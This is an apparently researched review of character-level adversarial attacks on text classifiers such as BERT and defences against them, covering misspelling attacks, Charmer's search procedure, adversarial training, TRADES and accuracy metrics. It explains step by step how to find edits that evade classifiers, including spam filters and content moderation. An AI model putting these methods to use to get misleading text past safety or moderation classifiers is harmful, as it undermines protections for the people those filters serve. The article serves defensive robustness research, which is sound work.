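# Defences against character-level text attacks: adversarial training, graph-based recovery and their limits

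## How changed characters mislead a text classifier, and how a defence is scored

A text classifier is a program that assigns text a label from a fixed list, such as spam or not spam, favourable or hostile film review, or sport or business news. A character-level attack changes a few characters to make the classifier choose the wrong label while people still read the text correctly. The practice is older than the neural networks it now targets. Spammers have misspelled words for years to get past filters, and *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025), a survey of the field, describes the same trick being used against automatic content moderation.

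Defences fall into two families. One trains the classifier on misspelled text to teach it to give the same answer with or without the misspelling. The other, recovery, replaces a possibly corrupted word with a likely original, or with a code that the original shares, before or while the classifier processes the sentence. Several recovery methods use a graph, a network of words or characters that links items an attacker could turn into one another. The measured performance of any defence depends heavily on what the attacker may change and on which of several accuracy figures the experimenters report.

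### From letters to a label

*Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) gives the example of a line from a film review, "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness", which a sentiment classifier labels positive. Swapping two neighbouring letters to make "beuatiful" turns the label negative, as does dropping one letter to make "dwnbeat".

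*TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model processes text. A tokeniser first cuts the string into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. Each token has an integer ID, which the model uses to look up an embedding, a vector of numbers, in a table. The network then combines the embeddings of all the tokens, layer by layer, into one score for each label, and the classifier picks the label with the highest score. The steps after tokenisation use only the IDs, not the letters, so nothing in them registers that "beuatiful" and "beautiful" differ by one swap, and the two words' lists of IDs may have little in common.

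Most current models use subword tokenisation. The tokeniser gives common words their own tokens and splits rarer strings, usually including misspelled words, into pieces. Altıntaş and colleagues give the example of "doctor" misspelled as "doctro". The tokeniser of mBERT, a multilingual version of the language model BERT, has a single token for the correct word but splits the typo into "doc" and "tro". GPT-4o's tokeniser splits it into "doct" and "ro", and Llama-3.2's into "do", "ct" and "ro". The model then receives embeddings for these fragments instead of the one it learned for "doctor".

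Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, measured this effect across five families of tokeniser. With random noise at a rate of one unit in ten, changing a single character altered 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, whereas deleting a whole word altered only 1.0 to 1.7. But when they matched the two kinds of damage for the number of tokens changed, a word edit moved the model's internal representation of the sentence about three times as far as a character edit did. Per token changed, losing a content word is therefore worse than having it respelled.

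A harmful edit does not always split a word into smaller tokens. Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen models that differed only in their tokenisers, and changed "week" to "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week. Six of the models then answered wrongly, although both words exist as whole tokens. A dictionary check would not have caught the edit, because "weak" is a real word with a different meaning.

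Making the model bigger helps only a little on average. In the same work, models of 300 million, one billion and seven billion parameters with a common tokeniser lost an average of 26%, 26% and 22% of their accuracy under the benchmark's natural perturbations. The noise category, which includes typos, was the exception to this flat pattern, so scale may help against misspelling. But the benchmark used errors that ordinary writers make, not errors an attacker had picked to do the most harm.

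### The edits an attacker can make

Four operations cover nearly all character-level attacks. Starting from "Hello", an insertion gives "Helloo", a deletion gives "Helo" and a substitution gives "Hallo". A swap exchanges two neighbouring characters, turning "nice" into "ncie". Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. In an example from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024), "Haloo" is at distance two from "Hello".

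One can compute the distance recursively. If either string is empty, the distance is the length of the other. If both strings begin with the same letter, the distance is unchanged when that letter is removed from both. Otherwise, it is one more than the smallest distance that results from removing the first letter of one string, of the other, or of both. Under this definition a swap counts as two edits, but several papers count it as one because a typist makes it in a single slip. A budget of "one edit" can therefore mean slightly different things in different experiments.

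The number of possible edits limits how thorough an attack can be. A sentence of *n* characters has 2*n* + 1 places to edit, counting the *n* characters and the *n* + 1 gaps before, between and after them. With an alphabet of *m* characters, at most (2*n* + 1)(*m* + 1) different sentences are within one edit, few enough for a computer to try them all. Each further edit multiplies the number, so exhaustive search soon becomes impractical.

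A word-level attack replaces whole words, usually with similar ones, such as "film" for "movie". This introduces no misspellings, so a spelling corrector has nothing to correct. The change is also larger than it looks. In tests by Abad Rocamora and colleagues on a BERT sentiment classifier, TextFooler, a widely used word-level attack, changed sentences by 17 characters on average, compared with 1.5 for their own character-level attack, Charmer. They also cite another word-level attack whose developers found that 56.5% of the sentences it altered had changed in meaning. If the meaning has changed, the classifier's new label may be correct, so success rates for word-level attacks are harder to interpret than those for misspellings.

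### The data

This research often uses three public text collections and one benchmark. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, with human judgements of whether the sentiment is positive or negative. It is also one of the nine English sentence-understanding tasks in the benchmark *GLUE* (2018). IMDb contains whole film reviews. AG-News contains news items in four categories (world, sport, business, and science and technology). *Text Understanding from Scratch* (2015) set its usual form, with 30,000 training and 1,900 test items in each category.

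The same number of edits is a much harsher test on short texts than on long ones. In *Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) trained small classifiers of the same type on several of these collections and tried every possible single edit. On SST-2, the worst edit cut accuracy from 64.0% to 39.7%. On IMDb, where one letter is a far smaller part of the text, accuracy fell only from 74.6% to 67.4%.

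### A worked attack: Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton

The attack that Pruthi and colleagues ran in 2019 became a reference point for later defences. The attacker may swap two adjacent letters, drop a letter, insert a letter, or replace a letter with one next to it on a QWERTY keyboard. Only the internal letters of a word may change, and the attacker must leave alone stopwords (very common words such as "the") and words of fewer than four letters. These restrictions come from psycholinguistic work on garbled words, which people read easily as long as the outer letters stay in place. They also favour the defender, and Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues later found that two recovery defences fail once the attacker ignores some of the restrictions.

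To find a one-edit attack, the program tries every permitted edit until one flips the classifier's answer. Trying every pair of edits would take too long, so the program searches greedily for two-edit attacks. It keeps the single edit that left the classifier least confident, then tries every permitted edit on the remaining words.

The main target was BERT, a language model from 2018 that researchers adapt to a task by further training on labelled examples. BERT correctly classified 90.3% of the review sentences in SST-2. One well-chosen character edit per sentence reduced that to 45.8%, and two edits reduced it to 24.6%. Even with one edit, BERT was less accurate than a program that gives every sentence the same label, which would get about half of them right regardless of misspellings.

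Pruthi and colleagues also attacked three versions of a BiLSTM, an older type of network that processes a sentence in both directions. The versions differ only in how they take in the text.

| Model and input format | Clean accuracy (%) | One edit (%) | Two edits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, words only | 79.2 | 58.6 | 40.2 |
| BiLSTM, words and characters | 80.5 | 56.6 | 35.6 |
| BiLSTM, characters only | 70.3 | 32.6 | 14.0 |
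| BERT, word pieces | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |

The word-only model lost about a quarter of its accuracy after one edit, while BERT and the character-only model each lost about half. This is counterintuitive because a model that reads characters or word pieces still has most of "beautiful" after a typo, whereas a word-only model replaces the whole word with a single "unknown" token.

The explanation is how many different inputs the attacker can produce. A word-only model maps nearly every misspelling of "beautiful" to the same unknown token, so the attacker can only delete the word in effect, or occasionally turn it into another dictionary word. A character or word-piece model treats each misspelling as a distinct input with its own embeddings, so the attacker can try one after another until the model misclassifies the text. The results by type of edit fit this account. A swap offers one option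 for each pair of neighbouring letters, while an insertion can put any letter of the alphabet in any gap. One swap left BERT at 64.1% accuracy and one dropped letter at 59.2%, while one keyboard substitution brought it to 54.3% and one insertion to 46.2%.

Character input copes better with random typos. Tao and colleagues trained four models in the same way and replaced a tenth of the characters at random. CANINE, which takes in single characters, kept 70% of its clean score on a sentence-similarity task, while three subword models kept 49% to 55%. The tasks and networks differ from those of 2019, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the two results are compatible. Random noise measures the damage from a typical typo, whereas an attack measures the damage from the worst typo among thousands. Character input helps with typical typos, but the sheer variety of possible inputs is a disadvantage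 under attack. A good score on noisy text is therefore weak evidence of resistance to an attacker.

To check whether the edited reviews still meant the same to people, Pruthi and colleagues examined 50 reviews that the classifier got wrong after the attack altered them, along with 50 unaltered ones. The sentiment was clear in 48 of the altered reviews and 49 of the unaltered ones. The sample is small, but a difference of one review gives little reason to think that the attack succeeded by changing what the text said.

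The limit of two edits is itself a choice. Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, kept the first and last letters fixed but let the attacker make one edit in every word. Even the four-word sentence "the movie was miserable" then has 431,842,320 variants. For an average SST-2 sentence the number is around 10^97, against some five million when the attacker may alter only two words. BERT's accuracy on SST-2 fell from 93.8% to 8.7% under a search that tried only a tiny fraction of these. (The starting figure is higher than the 90.3% above. Pruthi and colleagues attribute their lower score to training on whole sentences, where the GLUE version of the task adds labelled phrases.)

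### What the accuracy figures mean

Papers on these defences use "accuracy" for several quantities. Jones and colleagues define most of them precisely. Let *f* be the classifier, *x* a text with correct label *y*, and *B*(*x*) the set of all versions of *x* that the rules allow, including *x* itself. Let *a*(*x*) be the version that some particular attack finds. The expression 1[…] equals one if the statement in the brackets is true and zero if it is false. Then, averaging over the test examples:

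- clean accuracy = average of 1[*f*(*x*) = *y*]
- accuracy under attack = average of 1[*f*(*a*(*x*)) = *y*]
- robust accuracy = average of the minimum, over all *x′* in *B*(*x*), of 1[*f*(*x′*) = *y*]

The minimum makes robust accuracy strict. An example counts only if the classifier is right on every allowed version of it, and a single failure among billions sets it to zero. Since nobody can try billions of versions, researchers usually report accuracy under some attack, and that figure can only flatter the system: the attack may have missed an edit that works. Certified accuracy errs in the other direction. It is the share of examples for which a mathematical argument proves that no allowed edit changes the correct answer, and it leaves out examples that are in fact safe but for which the proof does not go through. Hence

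certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

Robust accuracy can also never exceed clean accuracy, because the unaltered text is one of the allowed versions.

All four numbers are available for a small classifier that Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher trained on AG-News. Its clean accuracy was 74.80%. With one edit allowed, the Charmer attack reduced accuracy to 62.20%. Trying every possible edit took 29 seconds per text and gave the exact robust accuracy, 62.07%, so Charmer had missed very little. The certificate took about a hundredth of a second but guaranteed only 38.80%. With two edits, exhaustive search ran out of time, so the robust accuracy is known only to lie between the certificate's lower bound of 13.93% and the attack's upper bound of 46.47%.

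Pruthi and colleagues tried every single edit their rules allow, so 45.8% is BERT's robust accuracy against one edit under those rules. Their figure of 24.6% for two edits is an upper bound, as they point out, because the most damaging pair of edits may not include the most damaging single edit.

Many papers on attacks instead report an attack success rate, which is the share of examples the classifier originally got right for which the attack finds an input that the classifier gets wrong. If *s* is this rate, accuracy under attack is clean accuracy × (1 − *s*). BERT's fall in accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8% corresponds to a success rate of 49%. Charmer, with up to ten edits and no protected letters, reached 100% against a BERT model on SST-2. It reached 95% against Llama 2-Chat 7B, a chat model from 2023, with an average of 2.6 edits, so the weakness can also affect models newer than BERT.

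Attack success rate can be a misleading way to compare defences because it leaves out the examples that a system gets wrong without any attack. Suppose one system has a clean accuracy of 60% and an attack success rate of 10%, while another has a clean accuracy of 90% and an attack success rate of 30%. The second system answers more examples correctly under attack, 63% against 54%, even though its attack success rate is three times as high.

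### Who the attack is aimed at

The same attack program can also give very different results depending on the system it runs against. In a static attack, the program computes its edits against the undefended classifier, and the experimenter then replays the edited texts to the defended system. In an adaptive attack, it computes its edits against the whole defended system. Suppose a spelling corrector processes each text before the classifier does. In a static test, the corrector changes "beuatiful" back to "beautiful", which counts as a success for the defence. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees that this edit fails and tries others until it finds one that the corrector leaves unchanged or changes into the wrong word.

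Both tests give upper bounds on the defended system's robust accuracy, but the static test's bound is generally much looser because it tries only one text per example, chosen for its effect on a different system. A high score on it shows that the defence undoes those edits, but is little evidence of how the defence would handle the edits an attacker would choose next. Robust accuracy is defined for an attacker with unlimited tries, and Pruthi and colleagues note that a real attacker may be able to query the classifier only a few times. Robust accuracy may therefore be too pessimistic for a service that limits queries, but it is the only one of these measures that a better search cannot lower.

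### The share of lost accuracy restored

Clean accuracy and the strength of the attack vary from paper to paper, so a raw score under attack says little about what a defence contributed. A more comparable measure is the share of the lost accuracy that it restored:

restored share = (defended − attacked) / (clean − attacked)

Here "clean" is the undefended model's accuracy without the attack, "attacked" is its accuracy under attack, and "defended" is the defended system's accuracy under attack. A defence scores 0% if it leaves accuracy under attack unchanged, 100% if it restores accuracy to its original level, and below 0% if it lowers accuracy further.

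An attack making one character-level edit lowered BERT's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%. Pruthi and colleagues' best defence against it, a word recogniser that predicts the intended words before the text reaches BERT, raised accuracy to 75.0%. The defence restored 29.2 of the 44.5 points lost, or 66%. Results are more usually reported as the share of original accuracy kept, which here is 83%. That figure is higher, but an undefended BERT scores 51% on the same measure.

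The formula accounts for lost accuracy on clean text only indirectly. With the word recogniser, BERT scored 88.3% on unaltered sentences, two points less than without it. Even if no attack had affected the defended system, it could have restored at most 96% of the accuracy lost to attack. For a system that receives few attacks and many ordinary sentences, those two points may matter more than the 29 regained under attack, so clean accuracy has to be reported alongside the restored share.

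## Adding misspelled examples to the training data

If a training set contains only correctly spelled reviews, nothing in it links "beuatiful" to "beautiful". The most direct remedy is to add misspelled copies of the reviews, with the same labels as the originals, and train on those too. This adds no new component to the system and does not slow the classifier down afterwards. How much it helps depends on which misspellings the experimenter adds and how they choose them.

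### Random edits and repeated retraining

Data augmentation uses randomly chosen misspellings. Pruthi and colleagues started from a BERT model that they had already trained on film reviews. They added as many misspelled examples as there were originals, each with one random character edit and its correct label, and trained the model further on the enlarged set. The edits do not depend on the model, so a program can make them all in advance with almost no computation. The main drawback is that each pass over the data takes about twice as long.

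The alternative is to retrain the model repeatedly on its own failures. In the version that Pruthi and colleagues tested, the loop runs as follows:

1. Attack the current model and collect edited texts that it gets wrong.
2. Add a random selection of them, with their correct labels, to the training set.
3. Train the model further on the enlarged set.
4. Attack the updated model and repeat, until accuracy under attack on a separate development set stops improving.

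Let *D*ₜ be the training set in round *t* and *f*ₜ the model trained on it. Let *x′* be an edited version of a training text with label *y*. The next training set *D*ₜ₊₁ is *D*ₜ plus a sample of pairs (*x′*, *y*) for which *f*ₜ(*x′*) ≠ *y*.

Most of the computation goes into searching for edits that fool the model. If a sentence has ten editable words and each has 150 possible edits, finding one that works can take up to 1,500 runs of the classifier. The search must be repeated each round because the model has changed.

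Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, limited this computation by attacking only a few examples at a time. Each round added 200 newly attacked examples to a pool, then drew 1,000 training examples from the pool and the clean data. Their attacks append a string of tokens to the text instead of misspelling it, but the training loop is much the same. Attack success rates on several tasks fell from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation in total. For every model size in the study, the attack success rate still rose when attacker and defender both doubled their computation.

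Papers use "adversarial training" for both procedures. Pruthi and colleagues reserve the term for retraining on failures. *Modeling the Attack* (Teja, Yadagiri and colleagues, 2025), a study of detectors for AI-written text, uses it for a single round of augmentation with a fixed list of edits. Sperduti and Moreo classify adversarial training as a form of data augmentation. *Better Robustness by More Coverage* (Si, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses "adversarial data augmentation" for adding examples that fooled the original model. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) distinguishes augmentation from adversarial training by whether the method uses any information about the model: augmentation uses none, and its edits are much weaker than an attacker's. Readers therefore need to know how the experimenters chose the edits to interpret a report that "adversarial training" worked.

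### What the two procedures did for BERT

Pruthi and colleagues ran their attack on both retrained models, searching for new edits against each. The figures are percentages of SST-2 reviews that BERT classified correctly.

| Attack | No defence | Data augmentation | Retraining on failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 90.2 | 89.6 |
| One swap | 64.1 | 68.3 | 69.2 |
| One deletion | 59.2 | 62.7 | 63.6 |
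| One keyboard substitution | 54.3 | 57.7 | 60.1 |
| One insertion | 46.2 | 43.6 | 50.0 |
| One edit of any type | 45.8 | 41.0 | 47.0 |
| Two edits of any type | 24.6 | 15.8 | 20.2 |

Clean accuracy barely fell, but neither procedure restored much of the accuracy lost to attacks. Against one edit of any type, retraining on failures recovered 1.2 of the 44.5 points lost, or 3%, while augmentation left BERT 4.8 points worse off than no defence. Against two edits, both procedures lowered accuracy. The best result was against swaps alone, where retraining on failures raised accuracy from 64.1% to 69.2%, restoring 19% of the loss.

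Even the gain of 1.2 points may be due to chance. When Si and colleagues trained BERT three times on IMDb, changing only the random seed, its accuracy under a freshly computed word-level attack ranged from 23.4% to 30.1%. On SST-2 the range was narrower, from 18.7% to 20.3%. The 8.8-point loss with augmentation under two edits is harder to attribute to chance.

Pruthi and colleagues report that both retrained models had a low training error but failed to generalise to attacks on new words at test time. The models had apparently learned particular misspellings, not that a misspelled word means the same as its original. Pruthi and colleagues also point to the feedback the model receives. A sentiment label covers the whole sentence, so a model can often classify a misspelled review correctly from the other words, without connecting "beuatiful" to "beautiful". A spelling corrector, by contrast,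 trains on the right answer for every word. This difference explains the lack of improvement better than it explains the drops in performance.

### How many misspellings the training set misses

The failure is less surprising given how many misspellings one edit can produce. Pruthi and colleagues' rules protect the first and last letters, so in the eight-letter word "charming" an attacker can swap five pairs of neighbouring letters or delete any of six letters. Inserting any of 26 letters into any of seven gaps gives 182 combinations, but six are duplicates, because doubling an inner letter gives the same string whether the copy goes before or after it. This leaves 176 insertions. Replacing an inner letter with a neighbouring letter on a standard QWERTY keyboard adds another 25 misspellings, for a total of 212. If the attacker may also change the outer letters and substitute any letter of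 the alphabet, the total rises to 441.

Suppose "charming" is in 20 training reviews, each with ten editable words. If each review gets one misspelled copy with one edit at a random place, about two of the copies will have the edit in "charming". The model then trains on about two of the 212 misspellings, while the attacker can use any of them.

The same holds for the training set as a whole. SST-2 has 6,920 training sentences, so one edited copy of each supplies at most 6,920 different misspelled words. The larger collection it comes from has a vocabulary of more than 16,000 words. Even at 100 misspellings per word, there would be 1.6 million misspellings, and the copies would cover less than 0.5% of them. Many words never appear misspelled. Sperduti and Moreo call comprehensive coverage nearly impossible, and add that any misspellings the experimenter generates will over-represent some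 kinds.

A neural network does not need to see every variant, since many misspellings share fragments, but the results by type of edit suggest that the number of possible variants matters. Data augmentation gained 4.2 points against swaps, 3.5 against deletions and 3.4 against keyboard substitutions, and lost 2.6 against insertions. The number of variants of "charming" rises in the same order: 5, 6, 25 and 176. Retraining on failures follows this order less closely. Its largest gain was against keyboard substitutions, but its smallest was against insertions, where data augmentation also did worst.

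Si and colleagues tried to fill the gaps without writing more text. Their method, a form of mixup, blends the vectors that BERT computes for two training examples in the proportion λ to 1 − λ, and blends their labels in the same proportion. Each pair can yield any number of new training points, including some that correspond to no actual sentence. Against PWWS, a word-level attack, BERT's accuracy on SST-2 was 14.8% undefended, 27.2% after training on examples that had fooled the original model, and 38.8% with blending as well. They ran only word-level attacks, so the benefit against misspellings is unknown.

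### Adversarial stability training

*Joint Character-Level Word Embedding and Adversarial Stability Training to Defend Adversarial Text* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports a much more favourable result. Its system differs from the BERT experiments in two ways. A small network builds each word's embedding from its letters, so a misspelling no longer becomes an "unknown" token. A program also misspells every word of every sentence anew in each pass over the training data, using a random swap, substitution, deletion or insertion. SST-2 sentences average 19 words, so each pass contains about 130,000 misspelled words, compared with fewer than 7,000 if each sentence gets a single edit.

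For a sentence *s* with label *y* and its misspelled copy *s′*, training minimises the sum of three losses:

*L* = *L*_true(*s*, *y*) + α *L*_noisy(*s′*, *y*) + β *L*_diff(*s*, *s′*)

*L*_true penalises wrong labels on the clean sentence, and *L*_noisy penalises them on the misspelled one. *L*_diff is the mean squared difference between the embeddings of the clean words and their misspelled versions. It makes these embeddings more similar before they enter the classifier, so it affects the predictions only indirectly. Liu and colleagues set both weights, α and β, to 1.

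They tested the system on SST-2, AG-News, DBPedia (encyclopaedia entries in 14 classes) and two sets of Yelp business reviews, one with two classes and one with five. The undefended model in the table is a BiLSTM that takes whole words as input. The defended model is their best system, which also uses a BiLSTM to process the letters. All figures except the restored share are accuracies in percent.

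| Data | Undefended, clean | Undefended, attacked | Defended, clean | Defended, attacked | Restored share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 81.2 | 50.4 | 74.9 | 67.2 | 55% |
| AG-News | 92.2 | 53.4 | 90.7 | 83.7 | 78% |
| DBPedia | 98.8 | 51.7 | 98.9 | 96.6 | 95% |
| Yelp, two classes | 95.8 | 82.6 | 95.9 | 92.1 | 72% |
| Yelp, five classes | 64.5 | 46.6 | 66.3 | 59.8 | 74% |

Liu and colleagues summarise these results by saying their models "can defend 93.19%" of the attacked examples. That number is the share of its clean accuracy that the defended system kept under attack, averaged over the five datasets. The undefended model kept 66%. The defended system's average accuracy under attack was 79.9%. The measure also doesn't show that the defended system was 6.4 points less accurate than the undefended model on clean text from SST-2.

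*L*_diff, the part of the method that gives it its name, seems to matter least. Liu and colleagues built a slightly different version of the system one component at a time and tested it on AG-News. Replacing word embeddings with embeddings built from letters raised accuracy under attack from 53.4% to 71.0%. Adding *L*_noisy, which amounts to data augmentation, raised it to 84.4%. Adding *L*_diff as well left it almost unchanged, at 84.3%.

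Liu and colleagues' attack makes many edits but does not choose them carefully. It ranks the words by importance using the model's gradient, which measures how sensitive the error is to each word's embedding. It then works down the list, making one random edit in each word, until the total edit distance reaches 30. That is about 24 words, more than an average SST-2 sentence contains. It never tries several misspellings of a word to keep the most damaging. On SST-2 this attack left the undefended BiLSTM at 50.4% accuracy, whereas Pruthi and colleagues' search left a similar model at 40.2% with only two edits per sentence. Liu and colleagues' defence therefore works well against heavy random damage of the kind it trained on, but their results do not show how well it would work against a search for the most damaging edits.

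### Why random and replayed tests flatter this defence

A model can score much higher on random edits than against an attacker who searches for a failure. Suppose a retrained model gives the right answer on 99.9% of all single-edit versions of a set of sentences. A test with one random edit per sentence would measure about 99.9% accuracy. If each sentence has 1,500 such versions, an attacker who can try them all needs only one failure. If failures were independent, the model would withstand every version of a sentence with probability 0.999^1500, or about 22%. Real failures cluster in particular sentences, so the true figure would be higher, but the gap between the two accuracies can still be very large.

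Testing a retrained model on attacks computed against the old one can also make a defence look better than it is. Si and colleagues used TextFooler, a word-level attack, to cut a BERT model's accuracy on SST-2 to 5.7%. They then trained BERT again on the same data with a new random seed and no defence. The new model scored 45.4% on the old attacks (the static test) but 3.5% on attacks computed against it. By the restored-share formula, changing the seed appeared to restore 46% of the lost accuracy in the static test, and 78% on IMDb. Retraining on misspelled examples also produces a new model, so some of its apparent gain in a static test would have appeared even without misspellings in the training data.

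Tests from 2025 and 2026 mostly do not resolve these problems. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) retrained a BERT spam filter on messages with several kinds of edit, including random one-character changes to common spam keywords. They then tested it on altered versions of 300 spam messages. Accuracy on the ordinary character edits rose from between 94% and 97% to about 99%, while accuracy on clean messages fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Accuracy on the edited messages had little room to improve, and the test was static because the researchers had generated those messages before retraining the filter.

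In a more informative experiment, they retrained BERT on only two kinds of edit, inserted letters and invisible characters, and tested it on others. Against deletions, swaps and similar edits, it came within 2.3 points of the model trained on every kind. Against homoglyphs, look-alike characters from another script such as a Cyrillic "а" for a Latin "a", it reached 79.7%, compared with 41.3% for the undefended filter and 99.5% for the fully trained one. Protection carried over well to related edits but only partly to a different kind. Sperduti and Moreo describe a similar pattern in a 2018 experiment by Heigold and colleagues, whose translation and word-tagging models performed noticeably worse on kinds of misspelling absent from their training.

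Other recent work points the same way:

- Tao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on noisy text and improved its AG-News accuracy by 13% at a noise rate of three units in ten. They set the noise by rate and did not search for harmful edits. In a separate test on BERT, training on character noise helped only against character noise.
- *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026) reports on six models for programming tasks, with separate versions for different kinds of typo and other changes. The evaluation matched each version with the kind of change in its training data.
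- *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models* (2026) found that adversarial training made five models substantially more resistant at a cost of 1–2% in clean accuracy. Attacks that altered diacritics or the look of letters remained highly effective, and the largest gains came against word-level and paraphrase attacks.

Howe and colleagues tested whether training on random changes protects models against attacks found by search, though they appended tokens instead of misspelling words. They trained models on random strings and then attacked them with GCG, a program that uses the model's gradient to choose the most harmful string. For small models, the attack success rate fell from above 95% to below 75%, so most attacks still worked, and larger models benefited less. Abad Rocamora and colleagues instead trained on character edits found by a search, and accuracy under character-level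 attack rose steadily during training.

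## Training against the most damaging edit

Training on random misspellings prepares a classifier for typical typos, but an attacker needs only one unusual edit that still fools it. A stricter form of adversarial training therefore searches at each step for the edit that most harms the current model, then trains the model on the edited text. Pruthi and colleagues' retraining on failures also used a search, but it sampled at random from the edits that had worked and refreshed them only once per round.

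### The min-max objective and TRADES

Let θ stand for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and *f*(*x*; θ) for the probabilities that the model gives to the possible labels of text *x*. The loss *L* measures how bad those probabilities are when the correct label is *y*. It is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to *y*. As before, *B*(*x*) is the set of allowed versions of *x*, for example all strings within one edit. The objective is then

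minimise over θ: average over (*x*, *y*) of [ max over *x′* in *B*(*x*) of *L*(*f*(*x′*; θ), *y*) ]

The inner maximum selects the allowed version with the highest loss, and the outer minimisation adjusts the parameters θ to reduce that loss. Robust accuracy also depends on the worst allowed version, but it is a count of right and wrong answers and does not change smoothly with θ. Training uses the loss because it does change smoothly, and so can be reduced in small steps.

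In practice, training alternates between holding θ fixed while searching for the worst *x′* and holding *x′* fixed while adjusting θ. If the search misses the worst edit, the model trains on an underestimate of its worst loss, so the quality of the defence depends on the quality of the search.

TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues proposed for image classifiers in 2019, separates accuracy on clean inputs from consistency under attack. Its loss for one example is

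*L*(*f*(*x*; θ), *y*) + β · max over *x′* in *B*(*x*) of KL(*f*(*x*; θ) ‖ *f*(*x′*; θ))

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean text. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities for *x′* differ from those for *x*. If the model gives label *c* the probability *p*(*c*) on the clean text and *q*(*c*) on the altered text, KL is the sum over all labels of *p*(*c*) · log(*p*(*c*)/*q*(*c*)). It is zero when the probabilities match. The weight β sets how much consistency counts relative to clean accuracy.

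Suppose a model gives a favourable review a 90% probability of being positive, but only 20% once "beautiful" becomes "beuatiful". With natural logarithms, the cross-entropy is 0.11 on the clean review and 1.61 on the misspelled one. The plain min-max objective uses only the 1.61. TRADES with β = 1 adds the clean loss of 0.11 to the divergence between the two predictions, which is 1.15, giving about 1.25. Only the clean loss uses the correct label, so when the model is wrong about the clean text, only that term pushes it towards the right answer.

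### Why methods for images do not carry over directly

An image is a grid of numbers, and the gradient of the loss gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel would raise the loss. The standard attack, projected gradient descent, changes every pixel slightly in that direction, adjusts the result to fit within the permitted limit, and repeats.

Text has no small changes of this kind, because nothing lies halfway between "a" and "b". An edit can also change the number of tokens. *Small Data, Big Noise* (Cohen, Simai and Shaham, 2026) gives the example of "card", a single token that becomes two, "c" and "rd", when the "a" is deleted. The gradient at "card" describes the effect of slightly changing one embedding, so it is little help in predicting the effect of replacing that embedding with two quite different ones.

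Abad Rocamora and colleagues tried to get around this by mixing sentences. They padded the embeddings of all the candidate sentences to the same length and averaged them using weights that add up to one. The weights can change gradually, so a program can use gradients to adjust them to raise the loss of the blend, then pick the sentence with the largest weight. But the blend doesn't correspond to any real sentence, and the sentence with the largest weight may not be the most harmful one. On AG-News, this attack fooled BERT on 86.9% of the texts it had classified correctly, with 7.3 edits on average. Charmer, which tries out real sentences, reached 98.5% with 3.7 edits and took only slightly longer.

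### How Charmer searches for an edit

Charmer avoids gradients altogether and runs the classifier on altered sentences. It finds each edit as follows:

1. List every position in the sentence, counting both the characters and the gaps around them. "Hello" has 11.
2. Put a space at each position in turn, or delete the character there if it is already a space, and record the loss.
3. Keep the 20 positions where this raised the loss most.
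4. At each of those positions, try every character that occurs in the dataset, and also try deletion.
5. Keep the altered sentence with the highest loss.

If the classifier still gives the right answer and the budget allows another edit, the search starts again from the altered sentence. The loss is the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the correct one, so the attack succeeds when the loss is above zero.

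The test with a space avoids most of the classifier runs. An SST-2 sentence has 214 positions on average. If the alphabet has 70 characters, trying every character at every position would take about 15,200 runs, while Charmer needs about 1,630. The test can miss a position where a space is harmless but another character is not. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues varied the number of positions from 1 to 70, the attack's success rate kept rising, but only slightly beyond 20.

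For the review "it's a charming and often affecting journey", Charmer needed one edit, "%harming", to change the label from positive to negative. The attack by Pruthi and colleagues, which cannot change a word's first letter, needed two edits, "chrming" and "acfecting".

### What this training did for BERT

Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained BERT on SST-2 with the TRADES loss, using Charmer, limited to one edit, as the inner search. They trained five models from different random starting points, each for one pass over the data. For comparison, they did the same with TextGrad, a word-level attack that uses gradients to choose replacement words. They then attacked the trained models with Charmer, again limited to one edit, and with the word-level attack TextFooler. The last two columns below are calculated from the others and are approximate because they combine averages. All figures are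 percentages.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Success of character attack | Success of word attack | Accuracy under character attack | Accuracy under word attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.43 | 64.02 | 95.16 | 33.3 | 4.5 |
| With Charmer | 87.20 | 20.34 | 95.17 | 69.5 | 4.2 |
| With TextGrad | 80.94 | 67.34 | 71.36 | 26.4 | 23.2 |

Training with Charmer restored 61% of the accuracy lost to one character edit. In Pruthi and colleagues' experiment, retraining on failures restored 3%, against an attacker with fewer permitted edits. The two experiments differ in more than the search method, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. The Charmer test was adaptive, since Charmer computed new edits against each trained model. With a single edit, Charmer usually comes close to an exhaustive search, so the measured 69.5% is probably not far above the true robust accuracy.

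This model lost 5.2 points of clean accuracy. If mistakes on attacked and ordinary texts matter equally, it makes fewer mistakes overall only when attackers have altered more than about one text in eight. A spam filter might meet that condition, but most classifiers would not. Part of the loss may come from the setup, however. The standard model's scores match those of a ready-made classifier from TextAttack, a public software library, whereas the defended models were trained on only one pass through the data. Their clean accuracy rose throughout training, so a longer run might have narrowed the gap.

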